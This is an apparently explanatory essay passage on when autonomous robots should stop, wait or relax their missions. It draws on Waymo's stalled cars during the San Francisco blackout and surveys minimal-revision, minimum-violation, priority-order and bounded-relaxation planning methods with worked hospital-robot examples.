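Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits at the intersection until the agent answers. Waymo writes that this caused no notable problems during the first hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about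 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. Waymo's later filing counts 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition, under which a car is stopped for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

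The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays and stops unrelated to a dark signal, and one car could stop several times. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 therefore does not give a failure rate. Nor is 1,593 the number of cars that stalled, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The authority also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

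The harm depended less on the number of stops than on where the cars stood and for how long. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies, from the city's records, 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

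A stopped Waymo also blocked an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire in Chinatown, a Waymo blocked a fire engine, and a dispatcher who called at 5:43 to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. Both the stopped cars and the people trying to get them moved were waiting for the company's agents that evening.

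The city and Waymo describe the start of the problem differently. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said at a March 2026 hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that trouble with the cars began almost immediately. The fire department's records partly support her, since the first crew to reach the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic. Waymo's statement is about how its cars handled dark signals, so both accounts could be true. City officials also caution that their records undercount incidents, because staff have more urgent work than writing reports during an emergency, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

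Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. This timing is consistent with a backlog, but the public record does not show how long each car stood still. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

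#### Why the cars waited

Early explanations focused on communications. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection to the remote agents. Smith considered this too, and also whether the cars had rejected the agents' advice or Waymo had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's later explanation, a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, is closest to the last of these. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

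The number of agents was probably only part of the problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each agent took 30 seconds per request, together they could clear 140 a minute. Even if all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, the last answer would have arrived after about six minutes. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the estimate is optimistic because agents also serve other cities and only some are certified for each kind of request. Still, delays of 40 minutes suggest that more was involved than one simple confirmation per car. Cars may have needed a new confirmation at every dark intersection, or they may have been boxed in or waiting for a crew to retrieve them.

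Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said at the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. Ending every trip at 5 p.m. would have left passengers on dark streets, but letting the trips continue sent cars through more dark intersections while the queue was growing. If the queue grew by 20 requests a minute, as in the invented example, it would reach 1,100 in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension.

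#### What the case is evidence of

The Waymo cars had a feasible mission during the blackout. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and cross, and they did so thousands of times. The stationary cars lacked confirmation, not a plan. The blackout is therefore no evidence of how often a robot finds that it has no plan, or of what happens when it relaxes a rule.

The blackout is good evidence about waiting, however, because a car waiting for confirmation blocks the same road and depends on the same people as a car with no plan. It cast doubt on two premises of the argument for halting, since an intersection is a poor place to stop and the answers to the cars' requests came late. The outage caused both problems, because it made the intersections confusing and also generated the requests. An estimate of waiting time based on ordinary days would have missed this connection.

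A specification could include not blocking the ambulance as an "always" requirement, $G\,\neg\text{blocks\_ambulance}$. A car can violate this requirement by standing still, whereas the hospital robot satisfies its own "always" rule by standing still outside the isolation corridor. A planner that classed every stationary state as safe would miss the car's violation.

Waymo responded by reducing how often its cars ask for confirmation. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff so they can respond sooner. The cars still treat dark intersections as four-way stops, as they did before. Whether the crossings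 are now less safe depends on how often remote agents used to catch mistakes, and Waymo's public accounts contain no figure for that.

### What regulators did afterwards

At a Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed its stoppage data were confidential, then voluntarily released the totals three weeks later. San Francisco has asked the commission to make the number, duration and location of such stops public and to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size.

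The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses autonomous vehicles, announced new rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds; one earlier call took 53 minutes. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report when vehicles become immobilised. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The department did not present the rules as a response to the blackout, and they partly implement an older state law.

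These rules deal with how fast a company responds, but a car boxed in by traffic or standing in water may be unable to leave a zone however quickly the company orders it to. Where the car stops therefore matters even when the operators are prompt.

The department has also acted against cars that kept going. In November 2026, it banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three of them drove into one such zone on 5 November, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said that the recent encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. A company that responded to the blackout only by making its cars less likely to stop could have more incursions like these.

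### Stopping rules

A robot with a problem can usually try something else before it halts. A stopping rule determines when it should give up, and the simplest is to halt after a fixed number of failed attempts.

*Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for a two-armed robot that helps a worker assemble aluminium frames. The worker gives spoken corrections such as "Move a little more to the left". A vision-language model, which processes text and images together, chooses a new grasp from a list of feasible ones. Before the robot moves, a second model checks whether the choice fits the instruction. Afterwards, a third compares images from before and after the movement to judge whether it worked. The program ends the task after three rejected choices or three consecutive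 movements that it judges to have failed.

Kato and colleagues chose the limit for rejected choices by examining failed simulation runs. When they allowed four to six attempts, the extra ones rarely helped, because the model kept proposing grasps that the program had already rejected. More attempts would help if they were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, since three would all fail 12.5% of the time and six only 1.6% of the time. Choosing and checking a grasp also takes about 30 seconds, so three rejections keep the worker waiting for about a minute and a half.

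A rule that counts failures depends on the program recognising them correctly. In a simulated test of 100 movements with OpenAI's o4-mini model, the robot succeeded in 94% without either check and in 100% with only the check before the movement. Adding the image comparison lowered success to 72%, because it sometimes classed a correct movement as a failure and made the robot plan again. On the real robot, 10 of 15 adjustments of the frame succeeded, and the failures seem to have occurred mostly when the arm hid the frame from the camera. A robot that mistakes correct movements for failures can reach its limit of three after doing what the worker wanted, so the failure report should include the images as well as the count.

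The limit also does not specify what the robot should do with its hands. The published algorithm returns a failure code and ends the task, so the robot aborts the task rather than halting. If the robot is steadying a frame that would otherwise tip over, the safe state is probably to keep holding it until the worker has taken the weight.

When the robot is only waiting, a time limit works better than counting attempts, because there are no failures to count. If the hospital robot left at once, the lift would get it to ward A at 10:12. If the staff had agreed in advance to accept the medicine up to 15 minutes late, the robot could wait three minutes for an answer before even the lift became too slow. A drone's time limit would depend on its battery, with enough charge set aside to fly to a landing place.

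A fleet needs its own limit, because each car's wait may look reasonable while the queue for agents grows. Waymo's new alert for a sudden rise in requests could serve as that limit if the company tied it to a decision, such as to stop accepting new trips once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. In the invented example, that happens in the first minute of the surge, when only 20 requests are waiting.

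## Relaxing a mission by the smallest amount

If the main corridor is still blocked, no repair has helped, and the hospital robot is going to continue anyway, its planner needs a way to compare the imperfect plans that remain. The usual principle is to give up as little as possible, which researchers have turned into two problems. In minimal revision, the planner looks for the closest specification to the original that some plan can satisfy. In minimum violation, it keeps the specification unchanged and looks for the plan that violates it least. Both problems need a violation cost, and methods differ mostly in what it counts.

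### Changing the specification

Kim and colleagues start from the automaton that represents the mission. Each transition between two of its states carries a condition, such as "in ward A and not in the isolation corridor", and the mission can only advance along that transition while the condition holds. A relaxation deletes parts of these conditions. It may delete "not in the isolation corridor", but it may not add an alternative such as "or in the car park", because one added alternative could waive several conditions at once. The distance between the old and new specifications is the number of deleted parts:

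$$\text{dist}(\mathcal{B}')=\sum_{(s,s')}\left|\text{parts deleted from the transition } s\to s'\right|$$

To find the smallest revision, the planner builds the combined graph of robot locations and mission progress, including moves the specification forbids. It labels each forbidden move with the conditions it would have to delete to allow that move. Then it looks for a lasso (a path leading into a repeating cycle) whose labels, taken together, contain the fewest conditions.

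Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, would solve this quickly if each forbidden move had a fixed weight, but the weight depends on which conditions the planner has already deleted on the way to that move. One condition can block several moves, so once the planner has deleted "not in the isolation corridor" from a transition, the other moves that this condition blocked there add no weight.

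Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof translates 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into route finding. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$".

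The graph in the proof has a fork for each of the $n$ variables, followed by a fork for each clause. At a variable's fork, one branch means "true" and the other "false". Both have a gap, and filling either gap adds 1 to the route's total. The three branches of a clause's fork also have gaps, but each is shared with a variable's branch, so filling the gap for "$x_1$ is true" also fills the gap in every clause that contains $x_1$. A route has to fill at least one gap per variable, so its total is at least $n$. The total is exactly $n$ only if one choice per variable also opens a branch in every clause, which means that the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding the route with the smallest total would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

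This result concerns the worst case, and many real missions may be easy. Still, an exhaustive search over $k$ conditions may have to try $2^k$ combinations, about a trillion for 40 conditions.

### A faster method and its errors

Kim and colleagues' heuristic adapts Dijkstra's algorithm. For each node of the graph, it stores the smallest set of deletions it has found for reaching that node. When it examines a move from node $u$ to node $v$, it adds the move's label to the set stored for $u$ and keeps the result for $v$ if it is smaller than the set $v$ already had. After finding a path to an accepting state, it searches for a loop from that state back to itself, and does not count again any deletions already made on the path.

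The method goes wrong because it stores only one set of deletions per node. In one of the paper's examples, two routes reach the same node with two deletions each, $\{\pi_1,\pi_2\}$ and $\{\pi_1,\pi_3\}$. The heuristic keeps the first set. Later moves require deleting $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$, so it makes four deletions, whereas keeping the second set would have led to only three.

The heuristic's error has no general limit. Another example is a row of junctions where the robot can take either a branch that needs one new deletion or a branch that needs two deletions, with the same two needed at every junction. The heuristic chooses the single deletion at the first junction, then faces the same comparison at the next. With 50 junctions, and one deletion that every route needs at the start, it deletes 51 conditions when three would be enough. A building where the same two access rules govern most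 doors is a similar case.

The heuristic always finds a valid relaxation if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the graph. Kim and colleagues also prove that its answer is at most twice the optimum on acyclic planar graphs in which all paths merge at the same node. This class is narrow, and it usually excludes the graphs of robots that can return to places they have already visited.

The heuristic did much better on random problems than these examples suggest. Kim and colleagues generated 200 problems at each of six sizes and compared the heuristic with an exhaustive search limited to eight hours per problem. At the largest size, 529 nodes, the heuristic solved all 200 in an average of 1.9 seconds. The exhaustive search finished 137 of them, averaging about 36 minutes each. When both finished, the heuristic's revision was nearly always the smallest possible, and at worst it was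 a third larger.

The comparison leaves out the problems that the exhaustive search could not finish, which seem to be the ones that need large revisions. At 529 nodes, the largest revision the exhaustive search found had 5 deletions, while the heuristic's largest had 30, an unknown number of which were necessary.

The paper also applies the heuristic to four missions:

| Mission | States and transitions in the graph | Time | Condition deleted |
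|---|---|---|---|
| A robot visits three areas in order, then returns to its start while avoiding the first of them | 85 and 910 | 0.095 s | Being in the third area |
| A robot places two objects at the same location | 36 and 240 | 0.038 s | Object 1 being at that location |
| A robot collects data at three sites in a fixed order and uploads it | 36,824 and 350,114 | 15 min 35 s | Being at one of the collection sites |
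| Two robots collect data, upload it and recharge | 65,966 and 253,882 | 24 min 23 s | The second robot being at its upload station |

These times come from a Python prototype, and the authors expect a version in C to be much faster. A quarter of an hour is acceptable while someone is still preparing a mission, but for a robot already stopped at a blocked corridor with medicine on board, it is longer than the delay the robot is trying to avoid.

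Understanding the answer can also take work. In the single-robot data mission, the formula mentions the deleted site many times, but the heuristic's answer refers to a transition in the automaton. Kim and colleagues had to modify the translation program to number every mention. They then traced the deletion to two places, one in the rule about the order of visits and one in the rule about what to do after an upload.

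### Keeping the orders that are worth most

Minimum violation leaves the orders as they are and scores the plans. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, split the mission into separate formulas $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ and give each one a reward. A plan $\tau$ earns the rewards of the formulas it satisfies, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total:

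$$\text{Rew}(\tau)=\sum_{i\,:\,\tau\models\phi_i}\text{rew}(\phi_i)$$

Tůmová and colleagues use a single search instead of testing every subset of the formulas, which for eight formulas would take up to 256 separate searches. Their automaton has one layer per formula plus a base layer. A run earns a formula's reward when it enters that formula's layer, and can leave only by doing what the formula requires. It may also skip any layer and forgo the reward. The best plan is the one whose repeating loop collects the most reward in a single round from the base layer and back. The search time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph, but the graph can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas.

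The paper's example is a military mission in which two drones and a ground vehicle try to rescue three captive friendly units guarded by seven enemy targets. Bringing a unit back to base is worth 10, and following a pickup order is also worth 10. Each vehicle that returns safely is worth 1. At least one vehicle has to be sacrificed, and the first and second units cannot both be rescued.

The planner's best plan scores 32. The drones destroy five targets, and one drone is sacrificed to do so. The ground vehicle collects the first and third units. The plan earns 20 points for the two rescues, 10 for the order of pickup and 2 for the surviving vehicles. The paper gives no computing time.

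Setting the rewards requires people to state trade-offs they might prefer to leave unstated, such as one rescued unit being worth ten vehicles. Each formula also earns either its full reward or nothing. If "medicine to ward A by 10:00" is one formula, arriving at 10:12 earns as little as never arriving. Someone who wants late medicine to count for something must write "deliver the medicine" and "deliver it by 10:00" as separate formulas. Kim and colleagues also point out that Tůmová and colleagues' method discards an infeasible formula whole, while their own is meant to change as little of it as possible.

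### The relaxed product automaton

Many minimum-violation planners use a graph called a relaxed product automaton. The version here comes from *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022), which takes the idea partly from Kim and colleagues.

The planner first pairs each robot location $x$ with each automaton state $q$, as in the ordinary combined graph. In that graph, a move from $(x,q)$ to $(x',q')$ is allowed only if the robot can travel from $x$ to $x'$ and the facts at its location allow the automaton to step from $q$ to $q'$.

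The relaxed version keeps the first test and loosens the second. An automaton step is possible if any combination of facts would allow it, even if those facts aren't true at the robot's location. The robot still can't drive through a wall, but it can go on to the next part of the mission without finishing the previous one.

Each mismatch has a price, which is the number of facts that would have to be different:

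$$c_V=\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{X}(q,q')}\sum_{i}\left|L_i(x)-\sigma_i\right|$$

Here $L_i(x)$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true at the robot's location and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{X}(q,q')$ contains the combinations of these values that allow the step. If the actual combination is one of them, the penalty is zero.

The hospital mission without its deadline involves four facts, each either true or false: the robot is in the isolation corridor, it is delivering medicine to A, it is delivering linen to B, and it is delivering meals to C. Say the robot has taken the lift and is handing over the medicine in ward A. To finish the mission, the automaton has to step to "everything delivered", which requires the linen and meals facts to be true as well. Both are false, so the step relaxes the mission by 2.

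In the isolation corridor, one fact is true that should be false, so the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step it takes from there. If the map shows the corridor as a single region, crossing it carries a total penalty of 1, and the robot crosses it rather than taking the lift. Dividing the corridor into three sections on the map raises the penalty to 3, and the robot takes the lift instead. The robot's choice therefore depends on the map's level of detail, even when the mission and the building stay the same.

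Kim and colleagues' distance works differently because a deleted condition stays deleted. Crossing all three sections at the same stage of the mission requires one deletion, even if the robot crosses them twenty times. But the ban on the corridor appears on at least one transition for each stage, so crossing again after delivering the linen would probably require a second deletion.

Cai and colleagues then combine the violation with the travel distance $c_P$ to give each move a weight:

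$$w=c_P+\beta\,c_V,\qquad \beta\gg 1$$

The planner looks for the lasso with the lowest total weight. A large $\beta$ is meant to ensure that it never breaks a rule just to save distance, but how large $\beta$ must be depends on the building. If distances are in metres and $\beta$ is 100, the planner will commit one violation rather than take a 150-metre detour. To prevent this, $\beta$ has to exceed the length of the longest detour that could avoid a violation.

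#### Cai and colleagues' simulations

A robot in continuous space has infinitely many possible locations, so Cai and colleagues cannot build the whole graph. Instead, they grow a random tree of reachable points, and the best path in the tree gets closer to the optimal one as points are added. A planner that stops after a limited time may therefore return a suboptimal plan. They also assume that the robot's equations of motion are unknown. A neural network learns to steer the robot by trial and error, with a reward for getting closer to the next goal along the planned path, a larger one for reaching it and a penalty for hitting an obstacle.

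In one simulation, a car had to visit three regions in order, return to its start and repeat the circuit forever, but obstacles surrounded the second region. In another, a quadrotor had to keep visiting three regions in any order but could not reach all of them. The learned controllers outperformed the alternatives that Cai and colleagues tried, and training was faster than with a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. When the researchers removed the obstacles that caused the problem, the same method completed both missions in full.

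A larger test used 50 random placements of 12 goals in each environment. The relaxed planner found a plan every time, whereas the team's older planner found none when obstacles enclosed a goal. This difference follows almost directly from the design, since a planner that may skip any goal for a penalty can nearly always return a plan. The experiments do not measure whether those plans were useful. Cai and colleagues' guarantee of minimum violation applies only if each learned controller can complete its part of the path from any starting speed and acceleration, and they have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

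### Substitutes and later deadlines

The methods described so far delete conditions or skip goals. People who can't have what they asked for often want a substitute, and Kamale and colleagues designed their planner to provide one. The user writes replacement rules, and the planner turns them into an edit system, a small automaton that reads one sequence of tasks and writes another, with a stated penalty for the change.

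Their example mission requires the robot to spend one time unit at region P1 and then two at P2. One rule, described earlier, replaces the visit to P1 with two time units at Q1, for a penalty $d_1$. A second replaces the visit to P2 with two time units at S1 and then one at S2, for a penalty $d_2$. The robot can apply either rule or both, which gives it three alternatives to the original mission, with penalties $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_1+d_2$.

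Methods that swap one moment of the plan for another cannot express these rules, because the substitutes take longer than the originals and the second rule only makes sense as a group. Each node in Kamale and colleagues' graph records where the robot is, how far the mission has progressed, and how much of a replacement rule the robot has carried out. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm then finds the plan with the lowest total weight. However, someone has to think of the substitutes beforehand.

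Deadlines can be relaxed by small amounts, since a robot can miss one by a minute or by a day. Kamale and colleagues describe temporal relaxation for time window temporal logic, in which a task must happen within a window $[a,b]$. The planner extends each window to $[a,b+\tau]$ and minimises the sum of the extensions. Signal temporal logic allows the same change, with $F_{[0,T]}$ becoming $F_{[0,T+\tau]}$. For the hospital's medicine, $\tau$ is 12 minutes.

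A planner that minimises the plain sum of delays treats a minute of late medicine the same as a minute of late linen. It also chooses one delay of 12 minutes over two of 7, which total 14, whereas a planner that minimises the longest single delay would choose the two shorter ones. In their bi-objective version, Kamale and colleagues balance later deadlines against changed or deleted tasks, so the user also has to decide how many minutes of delay a missing task is worth.

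Another common measure in signal temporal logic is robustness, the margin by which a plan satisfies or misses a requirement. It can favour odd plans when the requirement is out of reach. Suppose the robot must come within 1 metre of ward A's desk by 10:00. If it takes the lift, it is still 40 metres away at 10:00 and misses by 39 metres. If it parks behind the ward's wall, 3 metres from the desk, it misses by only 2 metres, so this plan scores better even though it never delivers the medicine.

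### Trading requirements against performance

Resilient control applies relaxation to the continuous choices a controller makes, such as speed or braking force. The controller minimises its ordinary running cost plus a charge for each relaxed requirement:

$$\min_{u,\,s}\; J(u)+h(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u)\le s$$

Here $u$ is the control action, $J$ measures the energy it uses or the wear it causes, $g(u)\le 0$ is the original requirement, $s$ is the slack, and $h$ is the penalty for that slack.

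Suppose a robot can meet its deadline only by driving hard. Arriving $s$ minutes late, for $s$ between 0 and 10, reduces the penalty for hard driving to $(10-s)^2$ but adds a lateness penalty of $s^2$. Arriving on time gives a total penalty of 100. Arriving 5 minutes late gives the lowest total, $25+25=50$. Doubling the lateness penalty reduces the best delay to about 3.3 minutes.

The mission in this example was feasible, but the controller relaxed it because missing the deadline scored better on its objective than meeting it. A minimum-violation planner would have arrived on time. Cai and colleagues choose a large $\beta$ to prevent this tradeoff, and a small $\beta$ would allow it. This may suit a delivery cart with a soft deadline, but the person who set the deadline should know that the controller weighs lateness against other objectives and may miss a deadline it could meet.

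### The hospital robot chooses the isolation corridor

Suppose the hospital's engineers give the planner three penalties: 4 for each missed delivery, 0.25 for each minute the medicine is late, and 10 for entering the isolation corridor. These values seem sensible at first because breaking the safety rule carries the largest single penalty.

The lift gets the medicine to ward A twelve minutes late, and the robot misses the other two deliveries:

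$$4+4+(12\times 0.25)=11$$

The isolation corridor allows all three deliveries on time and carries a penalty of 10. The planner correctly sends the robot that way, since this plan has the lowest total under the penalties it was given. Breaking the safety rule carries the largest single penalty, but the penalties for several smaller failures add up to more.

The result is also sensitive to timing. If the lift were five minutes faster, its cost would drop to 9.75 and the robot would take it, so whether a robot enters an isolation area would depend on how busy the lift is that morning.

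Raising the corridor penalty to 20 solves the problem for this mission. On a longer round where taking the lift meant missing six deliveries, the missed deliveries alone would carry a penalty of 24, and the corridor would again have the lowest total penalty. No fixed penalty is safe for missions of every length, which is one reason to use hard limits or a priority order instead.

If the robot stood still forever, it would miss three deliveries and incur a penalty of 12, so halting is the worst choice under these penalties. But the penalties don't account for the possibility that an operator answers after two minutes and has the main corridor cleared.

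The table compares the three choices under several measures. The rows on map regions leave out the deadline. In the last row, the hospital has added a replacement rule that lets the robot leave ward C's meals in ward A's kitchen with a penalty of 1.

| Measure | Lift | Isolation corridor | Stand still | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requirements broken | 3 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
| Mismatched facts, corridor drawn as one region | 2 | 1 | 3 | Corridor |
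| Mismatched facts, corridor drawn as three regions | 2 | 3 | 3 | Lift |
| Invented costs | 11 | 10 | 12 | Corridor |
| Invented costs, corridor at 20 | 11 | 20 | 12 | Lift |
| Invented costs with the replacement rule | 8 | 10 | 12 | Lift |

The plan in each row departs least from the mission by that row's measure. A proof that a plan is minimal therefore gives the hospital a reason to accept the plan only if the hospital accepts the measure.

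### Close to the formula, far from the intention

Kim and colleagues want the revised specification to stay close to what the user intended, which is partly why they search only for deletions. Their example of the two objects shows how far a revised specification can be from the user's intent. They mention that someone might send object 2 to location 3 after object 1 so that object 2 ends up on top.

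The heuristic deletes one condition, which is the smallest revision possible. Object 1 no longer has to reach location 3, so the robot leaves it where it is. The robot carries object 2 to location 3 and back to location 2, and repeats this forever. Someone who wanted a stack would probably have preferred to drop the requirement that kept object 1 away until object 2 arrived instead. The distance cannot reflect this preference because it depends only on the number of deletions, not on what the objects are for.

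Ties raise a similar problem. For the robot that visits three areas, three different revisions each need one deletion, and the heuristic returned the one that skips the third area. The three are equal by this measure, but a person might care a great deal about which visit the robot omits. In later work, Kim and Fainekos let users assign each condition a preference level, and the planner minimises either the sum of the levels or the highest one. This helps when users know their preferences in advance, but a nurse may not know how much the linen matters until she hears that the robot won't deliver it.

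The harm a poor measure does depends on how its result is used. Kim and colleagues present the revision to the user as feedback, so the user can quickly read and reject an unsuitable one. Cai and colleagues' method turns the least-violating path directly into movement. With the hospital's penalties, Kim and colleagues' method would propose the isolation corridor in a message, which a nurse could refuse, while Cai and colleagues' method would send the robot into the corridor before anyone had seen the calculation.

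## What makes a relaxation bounded

Under the hospital's penalties, the robot took the isolation corridor because that route was penalized but not prohibited. A bound can prohibit it. People set a bound before the mission, and it must specify which requirements may be relaxed, how far each may be relaxed, and who had the authority to decide. The agreement suggested earlier for the hospital, with the medicine up to 15 minutes late and the other deliveries postponed, becomes a complete bound once it also states that the corridor ban stands and that the ward's head nurse accepted the agreement on Monday. The robot may then take the lift if it would arrive at 10:12. If a queue at the lift would delay its arrival until 10:16, it must halt and ask, even though the lift is still its least bad route.

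A relaxation is bounded if it stays within what people have agreed to accept, even if a smaller violation was possible. The trip through the isolation corridor was the smallest possible violation under the hospital's penalties, but it was not bounded because nobody had agreed to it. A robot that arrives 14 minutes late when it could have been 12 minutes late has wasted two minutes, but it has stayed within the delay people accepted.

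### An infinite penalty for hard constraints

The simplest way to close a route is to make its penalty infinite. Cai, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications*, split the mission into a hard part $\phi_h$ and a soft part $\phi_s$. Their planner searches a relaxed product automaton like the one described earlier, but it tracks the two parts separately and gives each move the weight

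$$w=h+c_P+\beta\,c_V,\qquad h\in\{0,\infty\}$$

The distance and violation terms are unchanged, except that $c_V$ now covers only the soft part. The new term $h$ is zero if the move respects the hard part and infinite otherwise.

Cai and colleagues prove that any accepting run with a finite total weight satisfies $\phi_h$ completely. A finite total cannot contain an infinite term, so every move follows a genuine transition of the hard automaton. An accepting run also visits that automaton's accepting states infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula.

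The result depends on the assumptions that the hard part is always feasible and that it does not conflict with the soft part, as it would if the soft part required the robot to collect waste from a corridor that the hard part forbids it to enter. The guarantee also depends on the map, which Cai and colleagues' robot corrects as it senses nearby obstacles.

In their simulation, a robot patrolled a grid of 100 cells, visiting a base, a survey point, a report station and a supply station in turn while obstacles moved around it. It planned four steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. Halfway through the run, the researchers removed all the survey points, and the robot carried on with a revised plan. Each round of planning took one to three seconds. On a grid of 2,500 cells, the slowest round took almost 15 seconds, and obstacles could move in that time.

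The theorem covers only the constraints that people designate as hard. *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to deadlines and illustrates it with a simplified Pac-Man game. Avoiding obstacles is a hard constraint. Avoiding patches of grass, which represent risky areas, and reaching a pear within ten seconds are soft constraints. If the route around the grass takes longer than ten seconds, the planner can either cross the grass or arrive late.

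Li and colleagues multiply each violation by the time it lasts. This solves a problem from the hospital example, where dividing the isolation corridor into three regions on the map tripled the penalty for crossing it. Crossing three short regions takes as long as crossing one long one, so the penalty stays the same. But if an engineer classes the corridor as a "risky area" rather than an obstacle, the robot may still drive through it.

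### Strict priority orders

A priority order ranks the requirements. The planner compares two plans on the highest-ranked requirement first and moves to the next only if they tie. Suppose the hospital ranks the corridor ban first, completed deliveries second and punctuality third. Each plan then has three numbers, in that order: entries into the isolation corridor, missed deliveries, and minutes the medicine is late.

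| Method | Lift | Isolation corridor | Stand still | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11 | 10 | 12 | Corridor |
| Infinite penalty for the corridor | 11 | ∞ | 12 | Lift |
| Priority order | (0, 2, 12) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | Lift |

A plan that keeps the corridor ban now beats one that breaks it, however many deliveries it misses.

The vehicle planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* uses such an order. In its running example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and the rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. The planner assigns each violation one of a few severity levels. Waiting behind the car scores (0, 5, 0) because it breaks only the progress rule, but severely. Overtaking and returning to the lane scores (0, 1, 1), so the planner overtakes. A trajectory that hits the car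 scores (1, 4, 0) and ranks last.

The planner combines these levels into one score using weights of 32, 4 and 1 for the rules, so overtaking scores 5, waiting 20 and the collision 48. The hospital also used a weighted sum, but its corridor penalty failed because nothing limited how many missed deliveries could add up against it. The planner's sum cannot fail that way because every violation has a maximum level. The lane rule can contribute at most 3, less than the 4 for one level of lost progress. Lane and progress together can contribute at most $6\times4+3=27$, less than the 32 for a collision.

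In a test with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, a planner that samples possible trajectories took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time and fixes each result before moving to the next, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Because the planner relies on sampling, it doesn't always find the best trajectory. A rival solver, Frenetix, found a plan with a lower violation score in about a quarter of the scenarios. A car using the planner could therefore sometimes break a rule more than necessary. The planner has not yet been tested on real roads.

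If the control instance does not approve a manoeuvre, the car carries out a fail-safe one that at least avoids a collision. A person probably could not approve each plan, because the planner looks only three seconds ahead and replaces its plan every 0.2 seconds. People could more realistically approve the order of the rules in advance and leave the individual plans to an automated check.

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite used priorities set beforehand to decide which observations to drop. It carried a planner called CASPER from the early 2000s until its retirement in 2017. When onboard software detected something like a volcanic eruption in an image, CASPER could schedule another look and drop a lower-priority observation to make room. More than a decade of use is good evidence that people can delegate this kind of decision. The conditions were favourable, though. The satellite could often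 take a missed image on a later pass and there was nobody nearby to hurt, so the risk was different from that of letting a hospital robot drop deliveries.

A priority order also doesn't limit how far a requirement can be relaxed. If the lift were out of service until 14:00, a robot following only the order would still deliver the medicine four hours late rather than use the isolation corridor, and it would never stop and ask. The hospital has to add the 15-minute limit to make the relaxation bounded.

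### Lists of permitted substitutes

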